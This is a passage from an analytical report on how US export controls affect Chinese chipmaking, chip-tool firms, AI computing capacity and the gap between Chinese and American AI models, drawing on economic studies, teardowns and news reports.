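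Hayakawa and Yang suspect that the rise in R&D intensity partly reflects shrinking assets rather than more research. They matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found no clear change in R&D spending, while the listed firms' total assets fell by about 6%. If a firm keeps spending $10 million on R&D while its assets shrink from $100 million to $94 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10% to 10.6%.

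This is a good warning about ratios, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. A 6% fall in assets raises the ratio by only about 6%, well short of 16.58%. Hu and colleagues also found that R&D spending itself rose, though Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate did not account for how American officials choose firms. The fall in assets that Hayakawa and Yang found disappeared when they used a second statistical method.

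The study also found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23% in the year of listing, with the increase going mainly to firms whose licence applications American officials presume they will refuse. R&D spending may therefore have remained stable because the Chinese government paid to support it, rather than because the listing did little harm.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports the largest estimates of harm. It found that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its workforce by 33% over five years. Listing had no clear effect on the firm's solvency.

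These figures rest on 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese organisations, because the others had too little financial data. A firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing to be included, so the study provides little evidence about firms that closed. It may exaggerate the decline of firms that survived, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new company under another name. Such a move would look like a collapse in the listed firm's accounts. Hayakawa and Yang found no clear fall in the income of publicly traded firms soon after they were added to the list, so a 58% loss is unlikely to be typical of the whole list.

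### Why the results differ

| Study | Control and years covered | Comparison firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule, 2000–2013 | Importers of the dropped goods | More patents, perhaps more R&D |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2006–2021 | Similar patent histories | Fewer patents |
| Hu, Zeng and Zhang | Entity List, 2013–2022 | Other publicly traded manufacturers | Higher R&D intensity |
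| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2015–2022 | Similar productivity, capital and subsidies | No clear change in R&D |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, 2012–2024 | Firms in the same industries | Lower revenue, fewer jobs |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies examine different controls. The 2007 rule cut off thousands of mostly private firms from particular goods, but they could still buy other American products and work with American engineers. The Entity List cuts off individual firms by name and may also deter their partners.

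Research takes years to produce a patent, so a study's results depend on how long it follows firms. Liu and colleagues could follow firms for six years after the rule. But most firms on the Entity List were added in 2019 or later, so a study that ends in 2021 or 2022 may cover the disruption but not the recovery.

Choosing comparison firms is a bigger problem in studies of the Entity List than in studies of the 2007 rule. BIS lists a firm because something about it is worrying, such as military customers or fast progress. Researchers can find an unlisted firm with the same number of patents, but they cannot match firms on the intelligence that led to the listing.

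The studies also count different types of patents. Liu and colleagues include utility models, which are Chinese patents that cover smaller improvements and receive a less thorough examination, while Cao and colleagues count only invention patents. A firm that responded to a control with many small changes would look more innovative in the first study than in the second.

The studies agree more about the targets' suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found that sanctioned firms and their customers lost profits and innovated less, while firms further up the chain became more productive and did more original research. Both studies infer these links from patent citations, so they are not fully independent, but the supplier results from 2007 are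 consistent with theirs.

For chips, the suppliers include Chinese toolmakers. BIS has since also restricted the parts these toolmakers need, but most of the data in these studies are too old to show whether the restrictions are hindering them.

### What the controls cost the sellers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS restricted between 2010 and 2022. In the weeks after a restriction was announced, the supplier's share price fell about 2.5% further than market movements would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all of them together about $130 billion.

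The total is imprecise. The estimated fall up to the second day after the announcement was 2.7%, with a margin of error from 1.5% to 3.8%, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion by the same calculation. The total also covers every industry, and it measures what investors expected firms to lose, which may differ from what the firms lost.

However, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to similar firms. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, perhaps fearing that these would resell to restricted ones. In three years they found no clear replacements at home or in allied countries. Meanwhile, foreign firms that supplied the restricted Chinese companies earned more, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

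*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper from August 2026, describes a similar spillover from the 2014 American controls on Russia. Affected American exporters also sold less of other products and less to other countries. If the same happens with China, counting only lost sales to China would understate the cost.

Export controls can reduce a company's sales without reducing its research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. In the two years after the October 2022 rules, companies that had told investors the rules affected them increased their R&D spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the others. After Huawei's addition to the U.S. Entity List in 2019, both groups had increased their R&D spending by about 30%.

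The controls almost certainly did not cause the faster growth. The affected companies sold AI chips and the machines to make them, and an AI boom began at the same time. They might have spent even more on research with full access to China. CSIS also chose its 30 companies from a share index as it stood in September 2024, which favours firms that had done well. Still, the finding shows that a strong market elsewhere can protect a seller's research budget from a control.

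*Decoupling Risks*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, models a more drastic case than the present controls, in which American chip companies lose all their sales to China. It estimates the lost revenue at $77 billion by multiplying China's chip purchases in 2024, about $151 billion, by the American share of them, 50.7%. Because the industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on R&D, the model cuts R&D by about $14 billion, or a quarter.

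The R&D loss is therefore an assumption of the model. ITIF considers it cautious, because companies usually cut the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls. But ITIF also assumes that companies cannot sell the lost output elsewhere, which is unrealistic for AI processors during a shortage. For restrictions aimed only at named Chinese companies, ITIF assumes a tenth of the revenue loss, or about $8 billion, which would reduce R&D by little more than $1 billion. This case is closer to current policy.

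### From ordinary goods to frontier machines

Most of these studies cover controls that the United States imposed alone. Chinese firms could often still buy from suppliers in other countries, and Bonnet and colleagues found that European, Japanese and Singaporean equipment exports to China rose after the American rules. The results may not apply to coordinated controls, which would close off those sources. Chinese toolmakers would then have more to gain from a substitute but less foreign help in developing one.

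The coordinated bans on Russia since 2022 don't settle whether such controls can limit the spread of technology. They covered goods that had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value, but Egorov and colleagues measured the effects on trade and firms' revenue, not on innovation. Russia also had a much weaker base of electronics firms that could supply substitutes.

Critics and defenders of controls agree on some of the evidence. In *Back & Forth 5*, a published exchange at CSIS, Macchiavelli, one of the economists who wrote the New York Fed study, worries that controls push China towards independence, but he concedes that there is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Girishankar and Borman, who defend controls in the same exchange, grant that they reduce American firms' sales and encourage substitutes. They reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway, so the question is whether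 it would have advanced faster with free access to American technology.

The firm studies address the right question, but their findings apply only to the kinds of product they cover. The goods in the 2007 rule ranged from electrical equipment to industrial machinery, and thousands of firms could each improve a product a little. An EUV machine can't be developed through such gradual improvements. An average over 10,000 importers is weak evidence of whether one Chinese consortium can make the machine's mirrors, or how long it would take.

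### Patents and production

A patent gives an inventor legal rights over an idea in return for publishing it. The applicant must describe something new but need not show that a factory can make it cheaply or thousands of times in a row. Chipmakers also keep much of their most valuable knowledge secret, such as the settings that raise a plant's yield, because publishing it would help competitors.

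A simple patent count gives a minor clamp the same weight as a new light source. Researchers try to correct for this by using citations or by counting only inventions that firms also patent abroad, but both methods have problems. Cao and colleagues note that a listed firm may lose foreign sales and so have less reason to file patents abroad, even if its engineers invent as much as before. Most Chinese inventions are also missing from international records. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which analyses 6.7 million Chinese patents, notes that the groups of related patents used in earlier research covered only 1% of the total.

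Han and colleagues found that Chinese firms in fields more cut off from American technology patented more but became less productive and less profitable. They describe this as "reinventing the wheel" because the firms spent money solving problems others had already solved. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may find the lower productivity and profits acceptable.

In chipmaking, patents and output can change independently. A plant that raises its yield from 20% to 40% by adjusting its etching machines doubles its supply of working chips but may have nothing to patent. A laboratory with a prototype light source can file dozens of patents years before anyone uses it to make chips.

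## What China can now make

Engineers can learn a good deal about what Chinese factories produce by taking the products apart, whereas patents don't show what is in production. Engineers at firms such as TechInsights remove the processor from a phone, strip it down layer by layer and photograph each layer with electron microscopes. The spacing of the wires and transistors identifies the process node, and construction details usually reveal the manufacturer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that physical analysis is an important source of evidence because SMIC had published no roadmap for its most advanced nodes.

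A teardown of a finished phone reveals only chips that passed their tests, so it can't show how many others failed, how many the plant made or what each one cost. Outsiders depend on leaks, analysts' estimates and company accounts for those figures.

### SMIC's chips without EUV

Heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor became the first to use SMIC's 7 nm process, N+2, in 2023, and that N+2 may be a close copy of TSMC's N7. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the next version, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 from Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. SMIC makes chips with both processes without using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

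Huawei's Kirin 9030 is made on SMIC's N+3 process, which TechInsights classes as a development of SMIC's 7 nm process. TechInsights found that N+3 scales much worse than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, so its measurements don't support earlier speculation that the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip. SemiAnalysis compared the chip with one made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, and found similar density. SMIC needed far more multi-patterning to reach that density, and its process is less mature and compares poorly on cost.

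Wire spacing alone can make N+3 look more advanced than it is. Its tightest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake chips, which use one of the world's newest processes. Yet N+3's transistor density trails that of Intel's process by 38%, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the SemiAnalysis teardown. Density also depends on transistor size and on how designers arrange and power the transistors.

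SMIC has to push its machines hard to print a 32.5 nm pitch. That is a half-pitch of about 16 nm, while a good immersion machine prints a half-pitch of 38 nm in one pass. One round of self-aligned patterning would only reach 19 nm, so SMIC needs a second round or at least three separate exposures.

TSMC began volume production of N7 in 2018 and N6 in 2020, about five years before SMIC's equivalents of each appeared in Huawei's phones. The next step will be harder because TSMC used EUV for a few layers of N6 but for many more at 5 nm. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have, in the near term, kept China from going beyond 7 nm.

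Huawei is also trying to make denser chips with the machines China already has. In October 2026 it launched phones whose best processors use a method called LogicFolding, which spreads a circuit over more than one layer. This shortens the wires and increases the effective density, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei forecasts that chips designed on these principles will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, which would not require SMIC to print finer lines. Extra layers raise costs and lower yield. If 80% of each layer's circuits work and the plant can't test them before joining two layers, only 64% of the pairs will work.

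### Yield and capacity

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges N+3 good enough for phone processors but not for data-centre AI chips, because it expects low yields on the latter. Size explains much of the difference. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

where e is about 2.718. With invented defect rates, a phone chip of 1.2 cm² and an AI chip of 6 cm² compare like this:

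| Defects per cm² | Yield of phone chip | Yield of AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |

Manufacturers can switch off the faulty part of some large chips and sell them as slower versions, so they lose a smaller share of large chips to defects than if they discarded every faulty one.

The best-known yield figures for SMIC come from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. In February 2024 they said SMIC's yield at 7 and 5 nm was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, the newspaper reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from about 20% the year before. By the formula above, a plant that gets 40% on the AI chip would get 83% on the phone chip, so the same factory could have a high yield on one and a low yield on the other. Neither report establishes the yield of N+3, which had not yet appeared in a phone.

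Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below in late 2025 range from roughly 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. They are rough because a plant can use many of the same machines to make older chips. If the yield is 20% at the low estimate and 40% at the high one, the number of working chips varies fivefold, and teardowns cannot narrow that range.

### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

China is further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though there is less evidence to go on. TechInsights found Korean memory in Huawei Ascend 910C processors. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is developing a replacement. Asian trade media reported in 2025 that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3 and planned volume production for 2026. Even on that schedule, CXMT would be four years behind SK Hynix, which began making HBM3 in 2022. The Korean makers have since introduced HBM3E and HBM4.

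In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 processors would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design. It said the first version would deliver 1.6 terabytes per second per processor, a third of what NVIDIA's H200 gets with six stacks, and the second would deliver 4 terabytes per second. These are the company's own specifications, and they don't show how many working stacks it can make.

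### Etching, deposition and cleaning machines

Chinese toolmakers have grown very quickly. The figures below are mostly from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*:

| Company | Main machines | Revenue in 2025 | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Etching, deposition, furnaces | 27.1 billion yuan in nine months | Gross margin down 2.8 points to 41.4% |
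| AMEC | Etching | 12.4 billion yuan, up 36.6% | Gross margin down 1.9 points to 39.2% |
| Piotech | Deposition | 4.2 billion yuan in nine months, nearly double | First-half profit down 27% |
| ACM Research | Cleaning | $901 million, up 15% | Gross margin down 5.7 points to 44.4% |

Naura's revenue in all of 2020 was only 6.05 billion yuan. Charles Shi of Needham attributes the falling margins to Chinese firms undercutting one another for orders that foreign suppliers used to fill. Piotech also bears high costs for new products that customers are still testing. Revenue is firmer evidence than a product announcement because a chipmaker has paid for the machine, but it does not show whether the machine makes 7 nm chips or much older ones. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from older nodes. For example, Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production.

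Before the controls, domestic chipmaking machines had about 10 to 15% of the Chinese market, according to CSIS. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. In etching and deposition it was 40%. The government reportedly has an unofficial rule that chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

The 35% figure probably counts machines rather than money, or leaves out some expensive categories. Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of the machines in use, while CSIS describes it as a share of the market. If it covered all machines in use, a rise of ten points in one year would have required Chinese plants to buy very little foreign equipment, and they bought a great deal. Company accounts also suggest a lower share of spending. The four firms in the table earned roughly $9 billion in 2025, if Naura and Piotech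 kept up their pace in the last quarter. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and ASML earned about $30 billion from China, including servicing. The Chinese firms therefore earned under a quarter of the combined total, even without counting Tokyo Electron. Including smaller Chinese toolmakers would raise that share somewhat, but probably not to 35%.

Tom's Hardware puts the domestic share at about 18% for lithography and zero for EUV. The 18% must be mostly simpler machines, since Chinese plants were still testing a domestic immersion machine in 2025.

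### Five immersion machines a year

In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna (carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026).

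ASML (2026) expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026. This figure excludes its roughly 65 standard EUV machines, so it is directly comparable with Aishengna's five. ASML plans to add 30% in 2027, for a total of about 169. If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna's output will rise from 4% of ASML's to 12%.

The Chinese machine reportedly resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008, and Reuters' source said it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's current machines. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, who distinguishes delivering a machine from qualifying it, which means proving that it can run around the clock for a year in a commercial plant.

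The machine is also not entirely Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that the version SMIC and Huawei are testing has projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. How the lenses reached China is unclear. If they came out of old ASML machines, Aishengna could not build many more machines without a Chinese replacement for the lenses. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that some other critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries have held back output. A finished machine would also need photoresist, and Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

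A month before the news from Shanghai, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale production of such machines in the mid-2030s. James predicts a viable domestic machine capable of 7 nm in 2038. Five machines on trial do not rule out either date, but they make 2038 look pessimistic.

These reports are not all independent. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources when it reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a machine from the start-up Yuliangsheng. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, repeated the story by citing the Financial Times, so it added no confirmation. Reuters' account is stronger because its reporters also checked company records, which show that Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and seven billion yuan of registered capital, and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.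 These records support the claim that the project exists. The output figures still come from unnamed sources, and a target for 2027 could slip even if those sources reported it accurately.

### How far along EUV is

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it with parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), it could produce EUV light but had made no chips by August 2026.

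Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment and still relied on DUV, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). This is good evidence that a programme exists, because Huawei gains little by admitting that it depends on older machines. But Yu was speaking about China's efforts rather than a Huawei machine, and WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) notes that there is still no timetable.

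In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of one component, the light source. It lists an output above 15 watts for its low-power model, though EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* could not verify that this was the model on display. ASML's sources are much more powerful:

| Source | Power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao prototype, 2026 | Above 15 W | None reported |
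| ASML, in production in 2018 | 250 W | 125 |
| ASML, latest in production | 600 W | About 220 |
| ASML, proof of concept | 1,000 W | Could exceed 330 |

The 600-watt figure comes from van Gerven (2026), *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, and the wafer counts for the two strongest sources come from TechSpot. Langdao's 15-watt minimum is a fortieth of ASML's 600 watts. If speed fell in proportion, a machine with a 15-watt source would print five or six wafers an hour. It might print somewhat more, since the time spent moving and measuring wafers doesn't depend on the source's power.

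It might also do much worse, because Langdao does not state where it measured the 15 watts. The collector mirror catches only part of the plasma's light and absorbs some of that, so much less power reaches the rest of the machine than the plasma emits. Langdao also lists continuous operation for more than 100 hours, or about four days, while a chip plant needs a source that works for months.

Weak light sources were by far the main reason that EUV entered production almost a decade later than planned, according to van Gerven (2025), in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. Langdao's staff expect to mass-produce theirs in three to five years. Even if they manage it, several steps would remain before Chinese plants could make chips with EUV in volume:

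1. **Stronger light.** The source has to reach at least 250 watts and stay there while tin debris and heat attack its parts.
2. **Mirrors.** A Chinese firm has to match Zeiss's, or the builders will remain dependent on salvaged optics.
3. **Wafer stage.** It has to position each wafer to within a nanometre. ASML's checks and corrects the position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.
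4. **Working chips.** The complete machine has to print them, with suitable masks and photoresist.
5. **Factory use.** A chipmaker has to run the machine day and night with an acceptable yield.
6. **Copies.** The suppliers have to produce all the parts again and again to the same standard.

Engineers can work on several of these at once. Reuters' sources said that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic. Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Both could be right, because a laboratory could print a few working chips years before a factory could rely on the machine. An analyst's comparison in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* suggests a long wait, because chipmakers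 didn't begin volume production with ASML's EUV machines until about 14 years after 2004. China should take less time because it is following ASML.

Developers have reason to announce prototypes early. Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, told Jo that publicity helps state-backed projects attract money. Another expert, Ahn Jin-ho, recalled that China claimed a few years ago to have developed an older type of lithography machine, but he has not yet heard of it being mass-produced. Langdao's specifications are still some evidence, because a potential customer could test them. Its claim that 90% of the source is domestic is less informative, since the company may be counting parts, and the other 10% could include a part that nobody in China can make.

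### Controls or industrial policy?

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's move to domestic chipmaking equipment. The timing gives this some support. China launched its big chip programme in 2014 and 2015 and has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it, yet domestic machines still had a small share of the market in 2021 because chipmakers preferred foreign ones, which worked better. After 2022, chipmakers had to consider that they might lose a foreign supplier, and the domestic share more than doubled.

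But the toolmakers they turned to already existed. AMEC was founded in 2004 and SMEE, the Shanghai lithography company whose staff have reportedly joined Aishengna, in 2002. Without such companies, the controls would have created demand that nobody in China could meet. Naura's revenue growth also weakens the case for a sharp change in 2022. It was 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Growth did not accelerate after the October 2022 rules, though such rates are harder to sustain as a company gets larger. Earlier controls may still have had an effect, since BIS had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

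China's spending on chips is also mixed evidence of the controls' effect. The government's main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion, about as much as the first two together. The controls may have persuaded officials to spend more, but the fund was already growing and a third round was likely anyway.

CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls arrived. The broad rules took effect only in October, so they cannot explain most of that year's decline.

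The most convincing explanation for China's progress in etching, deposition and cleaning machines is that public money built the suppliers and the threat of losing foreign machines to export controls brought them customers sooner. The unofficial 50% rule is industrial policy, but officials may have adopted it because of the controls.

In lithography, by contrast, China's planners wanted a domestic immersion machine by 2025, and the first ones are arriving about a year late and are still on trial. Aishengna was set up in August 2023, ten months after the October 2022 rules, which suggests that the controls changed how the government organised the work. Langdao is about two years old, but 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* credits its quick progress to a chain of earlier work rather than to sudden genius. The controls may have brought in money and urgency, but they also cut off parts and foreign engineers, and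 so far there is no sign that China is ahead of the schedule it set in 2015.

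## Effects on AI computing and military use

The United States wants its controls to hold back China's AI and the military systems that use it, but lithography machines are several steps away from both. Chipmakers use the machines to make AI processors. Data-centre operators connect thousands of processors, AI companies use them to train and run models, and armed forces may build some of those models into their systems. Chinese organisations have ways round a shortage at each step:

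| Shortage | Ways round it |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Import finished processors, with a licence or by smuggling |
| Processors in China | Rent processors in other countries |
| Computing power for training | Train more efficiently, or copy from published models |
| Advanced models for the military | Download published ones, or build weapons that don't need them |

### Huawei's output and NVIDIA's

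Huawei's processors are much weaker than NVIDIA's, so analysts convert both into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an NVIDIA H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates production in 2026 as follows:

| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power (H100-equivalents) | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

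Huawei's total is just under 4% of NVIDIA's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's margin of error.

McGuire reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If Huawei made 800,000 processors in 2025, its output would be 5.3% of NVIDIA's, a figure that The Wire China quotes. This share would fall to about 2% in 2027. McGuire considered 800,000 very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. American officials had expected 200,000. Even the highest estimate leaves Huawei far behind NVIDIA, and many of Huawei's processors contained dies from TSMC.

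McGuire concludes that the controls are working. The machine controls probably explain part of the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin. But Huawei's share is falling because NVIDIA is growing so fast, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own output nearly doubles in 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports a better sign of scarcity than the falling share: Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI processors abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

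High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits Huawei's output of AI processors more than anything else. Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 control, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million processors for the year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, while half use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. This forecast assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM twentyfold in three years, so a slower expansion would reduce Huawei's output further.

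### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The research firm IDC estimates that NVIDIA shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China in 2025, or 55% of the market, while Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*). NVIDIA says its share was 95% before the controls.

American policy on these sales has changed repeatedly. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this cut the gap between restricted and exportable processors from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The government would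 collect 25% on the sales by routing the processors through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The main argument for selling was that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it become a serious competitor. McGuire replied that Huawei was too far behind for that. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

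China received far fewer than three million processors. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that China had received very few. China allowed the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In its third quarter, NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed processors from the H200's generation. In November it said it was no longer shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 processors, less than 3% of McGuire's three million.

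China kept refusing most H200s after the United States had approved them. This fits better with the view of Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, that the Chinese government would rather create demand for domestic processors than with McGuire's explanation that China had refused the H20 earlier as a tactic to get better chips. Meanwhile, the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. So for much of 2026, Chinese import policy probably held back H200 sales more than American export policy did.

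### Computing power in China and abroad

About 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has over 40% of the American data-centre capacity but has received only about a seventh as much new AI computing power, which suggests that it lacks processors rather than buildings or electricity.

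Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They used the cooling equipment on each building to work out how much electricity the processors inside could draw, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the models it was selling about four months earlier. They arrived at about 113,000 processors, equal to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, because the satellite images don't show the processors.

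The ratio also changes as both sites grow. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by 27 November, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will open at Horinger in late December, which would bring the share back to 7%.

Chinese companies can make up for some of this by renting NVIDIA's best processors in other countries through cloud services, which American rules long allowed. Technopolis News reports, without giving evidence, that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell processors, and cites an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened abroad. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule on remote use could cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year. If that is even roughly right, renting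 has given Chinese companies far more computing power than the licensed H200s did. Because the rule has a 90-day grace period for existing data centres, it is unlikely to affect Chinese models much before 2027.

### A gap of months between models

Training an AI model sets billions of numbers called weights. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Most of the leading American labs keep theirs private.

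*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models trail private ones by finding when a publicly available private model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, even though export controls do not stop Amazon from buying processors. Factors other than computing power therefore also affect how good a model is.

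The gap is larger for some skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one at cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete and put open models about 4.4 months behind private ones, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Raschka notes that the real gap may be wider, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

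### Why a large computing gap can leave a small model gap

When training improves very quickly, even a large ratio between two sides' computing power can mean a gap of only a few months between their models.

Suppose one lab has a tenth of another's computing power. McGuire says the computing used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year, so assume that both labs grow at that rate. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. If methods improve threefold, each lab's effective computing grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 times a year, and the smaller lab trails by

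lag in years = log(10) / log(12.6) = 0.91, or about 11 months

If methods improve 60-fold, the lag is only 5 months. The smaller lab reaches each level of ability within a year of its rival, even though it never has more than a tenth of the rival's computing power.

By the same formula, Raschka's three months would correspond to a computing gap of only two to four times. That is far smaller than the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA, likely for several reasons. Chinese labs also train on NVIDIA processors, at home and abroad. American labs use much of their computing power to serve customers. Chinese labs can save effort through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models without permission. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the leader than for staying close behind.

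The shortage matters least for training a single model. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors. Horinger has more than that, though they are weaker, so China can carry out at least a few large training runs.

**Wide deployment** depends more on the total number of processors available. A single copy of a model can run on a few processors, but it can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many copies.

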